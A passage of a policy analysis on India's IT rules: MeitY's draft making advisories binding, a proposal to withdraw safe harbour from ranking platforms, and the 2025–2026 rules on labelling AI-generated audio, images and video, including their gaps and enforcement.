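MeitY called its draft amendments "clarificatory and procedural" and said they would improve legal certainty and make its directions easier to enforce. The draft would add some legal certainty, because in March 2024 companies had to guess whether a letter bound them. But the change is more than a clarification, since Vaishnaw had said in 2024 that the AI advisory was not binding. ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* (2026) described the earlier position more accurately, saying that platforms could contest an advisory or delay acting on it without a clearly defined legal consequence.

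SFLC.in cited the advisory on AI models as one that could become binding if MeitY issued it after the draft rule took effect. The permission requirement of 1 March 2024 would probably fail the draft rule's test, because MeitY stated no legal basis for it and nothing in the Act or the existing rules provides for such permission. The requirement to label AI output as fallible might pass if MeitY presented it as a way to carry out the existing duty on misinformation.

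The draft does not say who would check whether an advisory goes too far. A platform that thought one did would have to disobey it, wait for someone to sue or prosecute, and then argue the point in court with its safe harbour at stake. Many companies would instead comply, even with an advisory that a court might have rejected.

SFLC.in also argued that the rule would bypass Parliament. Advisories, unlike rules, do not go before either House. Parliament would have had a chance to examine Rule 3(4) itself but would have no say over the duties that officials later added under it, which makes this the most serious of the legal objections.

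The group also objected that the draft allows secrecy. The draft does not require the ministry to consult the public or publish its instructions, so users might never learn about a duty that affected their posts. The concern is realistic because MeitY did not publish the full text of its December 2023 advisory.

The Global Network Initiative, a forum on technology and human rights whose members include companies, argued in its *GNI Statement on India's Draft IT Amendment Rules 2026* that the draft would erase the difference between a lawful order and an administrative preference. It said platforms would follow both to protect their safe harbour, and would remove lawful posts as a result.

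Human Rights Watch (2026) made a similar criticism, but wrote that platforms would have to follow advisories "instead of" court orders or government notifications. The draft keeps the existing duty to obey those orders and notifications, and adds a duty to follow advisories. This endangers speech because MeitY could use an advisory to demand the removal of a whole category of posts without the reasons and the senior officer's approval that a removal notice requires.

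The ministry asked for comments by 14 April, then extended the deadline to 29 April. It promised not to disclose them, which encourages companies to speak freely but prevents the public from seeing what companies had requested. As of early December 2026, there were no reports that the ministry had notified the rule on advisories separately, the step an official had mentioned to Hindustan Times in August. The advisory on takedown notices that Hindustan Times reported on 2 December therefore appears to have no more legal force than the 2024 advisories.

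### The proposal to withdraw safe harbour

The November 2026 proposal to end blanket safe harbour for platforms that rank users' posts would change the Act itself. One official asked Business Standard who should be responsible if a platform inadvertently showed explicit content to a user under 18. Another said the government was still studying legal feedback and would have to consult the companies and others affected, which would take time.

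Officials were also considering whether platforms should give advance notice of major changes, according to Free Press Journal's *Clash With Big Tech*. SFLC.in (2026) described the same idea in its response to the proposal. A duty to notify would be milder than the permission MeitY demanded in March 2024, because a company could go ahead without waiting for an answer, though the government would still have a chance to object before a launch.

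Withdrawing safe harbour would weaken draft Rule 3(4), under which a platform that ignored an advisory would risk losing that protection. The threat would have little effect on a social network that had already lost its protection because it ranks posts, so the government would need a different penalty to make such companies follow its advisories.

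## Labelling AI-generated content: the 2025 draft and the 2026 rules

MeitY's first March 2024 advisory had a clause on synthetic media, which the ministry kept in the 15 March version when it dropped the permission demand. The ministry advised companies to label any text, audio or video their software produced that could be used as misinformation or a deepfake, or to embed a permanent identifier in it, so that others could tell which company's tool had made it. The 15 March version added that if a user changed the item, the metadata should identify that user or the computer that made the change. The clause did not specify a label size or apply to platforms that only hosted such content.

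### The October 2025 draft

MeitY turned this advice into a proposed rule on 22 October 2025 and invited comments until 6 November, according to Nishith Desai Associates' *Proposed rules for AI-generated content amid deepfake concerns*. An explanatory note gave the growing misuse of deepfakes on social platforms as the reason.

MeitY's draft *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2025* defined "synthetically generated information" as information created or altered by computer so that it "reasonably appears to be authentic or true". The definition did not mention AI or intent to deceive, and it was not limited to sound and pictures. Read literally, it covered a wedding photograph with corrected colours, an interview with the background noise removed and an accurate summary written by a chatbot.

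The draft would have required a company whose tool could make or alter such content to put a visible mark on every item, covering at least 10% of the picture. On a full HD video frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels, a band across the full width would have had to be at least 108 pixels high. On an upright phone video of 1080 by 1920 pixels, it would have had to be at least 192 pixels high. The draft didn't specify the mark's shape or how long it had to stay on screen.

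For audio, the label had to be audible "during the initial ten percent of its duration", which for an hour-long podcast is the first 6 minutes. The wording leaves open whether the label had to last all 6 minutes or whether two seconds at the start would have been enough. JSA's *Amendments to the 2021 intermediary rules* (2026) takes the stricter view, that the label had to cover 10% of the audio's duration.

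The draft also let companies choose between a label and permanent metadata, but required either one to be visible or audible. Viewers don't normally see metadata, which is stored inside the file, so a company that chose it would still have had to add a label.

Before publishing an upload, significant social media intermediaries would also have had to ask the user whether it was synthetic, check the answer by technical means, and label the upload if it was synthetic.

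According to JSA, the National Association of Software and Service Companies, an industry body, told the ministry that the draft was too broad, questioned whether it was technically feasible and warned about its effect on innovation. WITNESS (2025), a human rights organisation that helps people use video to document abuses, sent its comments on 6 November and said it appreciated the government's intent.

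### What the final rules changed

MeitY notified the final rules on 10 February 2026 as G.S.R. 120(E).

| Subject | October 2025 draft | February 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Content covered | Any information, including text | Audio, images and video |
| Routine editing, good-faith documents, accessibility | No exclusion | Excluded, on conditions |
| Services with labelling duties | Tools for making or altering content | Also services that help users share it |
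| Size of label | 10% of the picture, or the opening 10% of the audio | "Prominent", or a spoken notice at the start of audio |
| Metadata | An alternative to a label | Required as well as a label, where technically feasible |
| Unlawful synthetic content | No separate duty to prevent it | Technical measures to prevent it |
| Uploader's declaration | Large platforms | Large platforms |

The new definition covers audio, images and video "artificially or algorithmically created, generated, modified or altered using a computer resource". The item must appear real, authentic or true, and must depict a person or event in a way that is, or is likely to seem, "indistinguishable from a natural person or real-world event". The definition therefore covers a cloned voice but not a cartoon of a minister. It probably also excludes a realistic picture of an empty beach, which shows neither a person nor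 an event.

The 2026 rules no longer cover AI-generated text, as Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* notes. A false news report about a riot written by a chatbot needs no label, but a realistic AI-generated picture of the same riot would need one or might have to be blocked. JSA adds that text might still be covered if it results in a false document or electronic record, though this is hard to reconcile with a definition limited to sound and pictures. MeitY's FAQ on the rules lists fabricated certificates and official letters as prohibited synthetic content, but even a scanned image of a forged letter may fall outside the definition because it may not depict a person or event. A court would have to decide whether the definition or the list of prohibited content prevails.

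The rules exclude routine editing that does not materially change the content's meaning, and work done solely to improve accessibility, clarity or translation. They also exclude documents, research and educational material prepared in good faith, as long as this does not result in a false document.

These changes met much of the objection about breadth, and Mondaq's *MeitY notifies the IT Amendment Rules 2026* treats the narrower definition as an answer to stakeholders' concerns. The rules did less to address the industry's objections about feasibility. Companies no longer had to cover a tenth of every picture with a label, and they had to embed metadata only where this was feasible, but large platforms still had to check what uploaders told them. MeitY also added a duty to prevent unlawful content and shorter removal deadlines. Neither had been in the draft, so nobody had been able to comment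 on them. Companies then had ten days to change their systems.

### How the duties work, and where they can fail

Suppose someone uses an app to make a video of a cricketer praising an investment scheme, then uploads it to a large social network. The video is covered because it looks real and shows a real person. The app's developer and the network both have to make that judgment.

Other cases are less clear. MeitY's FAQ lists realistic AI reconstructions of events as synthetic content, but excludes illustrative teaching material. A history teacher's lifelike video of Gandhi's Salt March fits both descriptions. If the teacher made it in good faith, the exclusion should apply, but a pupil could repost the video without the lesson around it. The FAQ also lists cropping as a routine edit, although a crop that changes a photograph's meaning would not meet the rule's condition for exclusion. MeitY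 notes that the FAQ is not a legal document, so a company that relied on it would still have to defend its decision under the rule.

A service that helps users make or share synthetic content must take "reasonable and appropriate technical measures" to stop them from making or sharing unlawful content. Unlawful content includes child sexual abuse material, intimate images made without consent, false documents, material on making or obtaining explosives or weapons, and false depictions of a person or event that are likely to deceive. The cricketer's video falls under these prohibitions, so the app should block its creation and the network should block its sharing, even if it is labelled.

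Lawyers' summaries differ on how far the last prohibition goes. JSA treats everything on the list as prohibited. *India Just Drew a Red Line on Deepfakes* (2026), a post on the legal blog lawweb.in, limits the duty to content that both breaks the law and falls within a listed category. On JSA's reading, a network would have to block a fake video of a politician dancing at a wedding that never took place if the video was likely to deceive. On the blog's reading, the video could stay up with a label if it defamed nobody and broke no other law. The blog's reading fits better with the Constitution, under which falsehood alone is not a ground for restricting speech.

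The rules have no separate exclusion for satire. A parody is safest when it is obviously a joke, since it is then unlikely to deceive anyone, but software that screens uploads can easily miss the joke. Services that enable synthetic content must now warn users that misuse may lead to the loss of their account and to disclosure of their identity to a victim who complains. Disclosure could help the target of a sexual deepfake find out who made it, but it could also help a politician identify an anonymous satirist by complaining as the victim.

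If the content is lawful, the service must label it prominently, so that people notice at once that it is synthetic. Audio needs a spoken notice at the beginning. The word "prominent" suits different screens better than a fixed percentage does, but it leaves companies without a figure to design to. A small grey caption in the corner might satisfy one judge and not another. The label can also be lost in ordinary use. Someone who shares only seconds 20 to 30 of a cloned speech cuts off the spoken notice without meaning to hide anything.

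**Metadata.** The service must also embed permanent metadata or another technical record of origin, with an identifier for the tool used, as far as is technically feasible. The app can do this because it creates the file, but the social network often can't, since it may not know which tool made an upload that arrives without metadata.

Metadata is also less permanent than the rule suggests. A screenshot creates a new image file without the original's metadata, and filming one phone's screen with another creates a new video without it. Software that compresses an upload or changes its format may also remove the metadata. An invisible watermark, which is a pattern hidden in the picture or sound itself, can survive some of these changes, and the rule's wording on "other appropriate" technical mechanisms would allow one. To find the watermark, a platform needs a detector that recognises that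 particular type.

Only significant social media intermediaries have to ask uploaders whether content is synthetic. MeitY's example is a yes-or-no question before publication, followed by a check of the file's metadata and other detection signals. Accurate labelling depends heavily on the check, because a fraudster will answer no, and an honest user may do the same about a video forwarded by a relative without knowing where it came from.

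Even a good detector makes many mistakes when most uploads are genuine. In a hypothetical example, 50,000 of a million uploads are synthetic, and a detector catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 2% of genuine uploads. It would correctly flag 45,000 uploads and miss 5,000. It would also flag 19,000 genuine ones, so about 30% of the resulting labels would be wrong. The platform could require stronger evidence before applying a label, but it would then miss more fakes.

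Wrongly labelling genuine footage as AI-generated matters most when it shows something that powerful people would like to deny, such as an assault by the police. Once viewers are used to seeing labels on synthetic videos, they may also trust an unlabelled fake more than they would have before.

A large platform is deemed to have failed in its due diligence, and so risks losing its safe harbour, if it "knowingly permitted, promoted, or failed to act upon" synthetic content that breaks the rules. An honest mistake by its detection software does not obviously meet that test. But once a user has complained about a particular video, the platform would find it hard to claim it didn't know.

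A service must not enable users to remove or suppress the label or the metadata. MeitY's examples of banned features are a "remove watermark" button and an option to export without metadata. The ban applies to the service's own features, so it cannot stop someone from cropping out the label with another program. It is unclear whether a platform breaks the ban if its ordinary compression strips metadata from every upload. The platform's defence would probably rely on the reference to technical feasibility.

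The scheme is weakest where no intermediary is involved. Anyone can download a freely available model, run it on a home computer and produce an unlabelled video. A developer abroad with no business in India has little to fear from losing safe harbour there. Even a large AI company might argue that it is not an intermediary for what its own model produces, a question the government left open in July 2026. Whether such videos are labelled depends on the platform where someone uploads them, and smaller platforms do not have to ask for a declaration. Messaging is another gap. Digital Policy Alert's *India* lists messaging services among the businesses affected, but a service with end-to-end encryption cannot inspect a private video on its own servers.

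### Guidance, proposals and enforcement since February 2026

MeitY corrected the rules on 26 February, six days after they took effect. Its *Corrigenda* (2026) added references to the criminal code in two places where the notification had cited only the code of criminal procedure. The correction did not affect the labelling duties.

On 21 April, the ministry proposed a bigger change, replacing "prominent visibility" with a "continuous and clearly visible display" of the label throughout the content, so a notice only in the opening seconds of a video would no longer be enough. It added this to the March 2026 draft amendments and extended the deadline for comments to 7 May, according to ThePrint's *Govt pitches continuous on-screen label for AI-generated content, extends public feedback deadline* (2026).

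The proposal would solve part of the problem with shared excerpts, since any excerpt from a labelled video would show the label. It would do less for cloned voices, because the new wording concerns visible display and a recording could still carry its only notice at the start. The February rules fix neither the size nor the duration of a label. The proposal would require the label to stay on screen throughout, but it would not bring back a minimum size, so a small label could be enough if it was clearly visible. By early December 2026 there was no report that MeitY had adopted the change.

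In August 2026 the government warned Meta to curb AI-generated content or face enforcement (McConvey, 2026, *India warns Meta to curb AI-generated content or face enforcement*). IANS's *India Tightens Deepfake Rules* (2026), published the same month, named two detection tools that the government had introduced, Saakshya and AI Vishleshak. Platforms are still responsible for checking uploaders' declarations.

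There is little public information on how well platforms carry it out. *AI Safe Harbour Rules* reports the government's July answer to Parliament in detail, but gives no figures on how many items platforms had labelled or how many false declarations they had caught. A count of labels alone would be less useful than both figures, because it would rise whether platforms were finding more fakes or mislabelling more genuine videos.

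The court cases over the Sahyog portal concern removal notices, so a ruling might not settle whether the labelling duties are lawful. A challenge to those duties would probably focus on the ban on deceptive depictions, which requires platforms to block speech before publication without an order from a court or an official.

The government has also approached publishers, which produce their own content. In a November 2026 advisory, it asked streaming services and news sites to take more care in nine areas, including AI-generated content, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre asks OTT platforms, news sites to time-stamp visuals* (2026). Private satellite television channels had received similar directions less than two weeks earlier.
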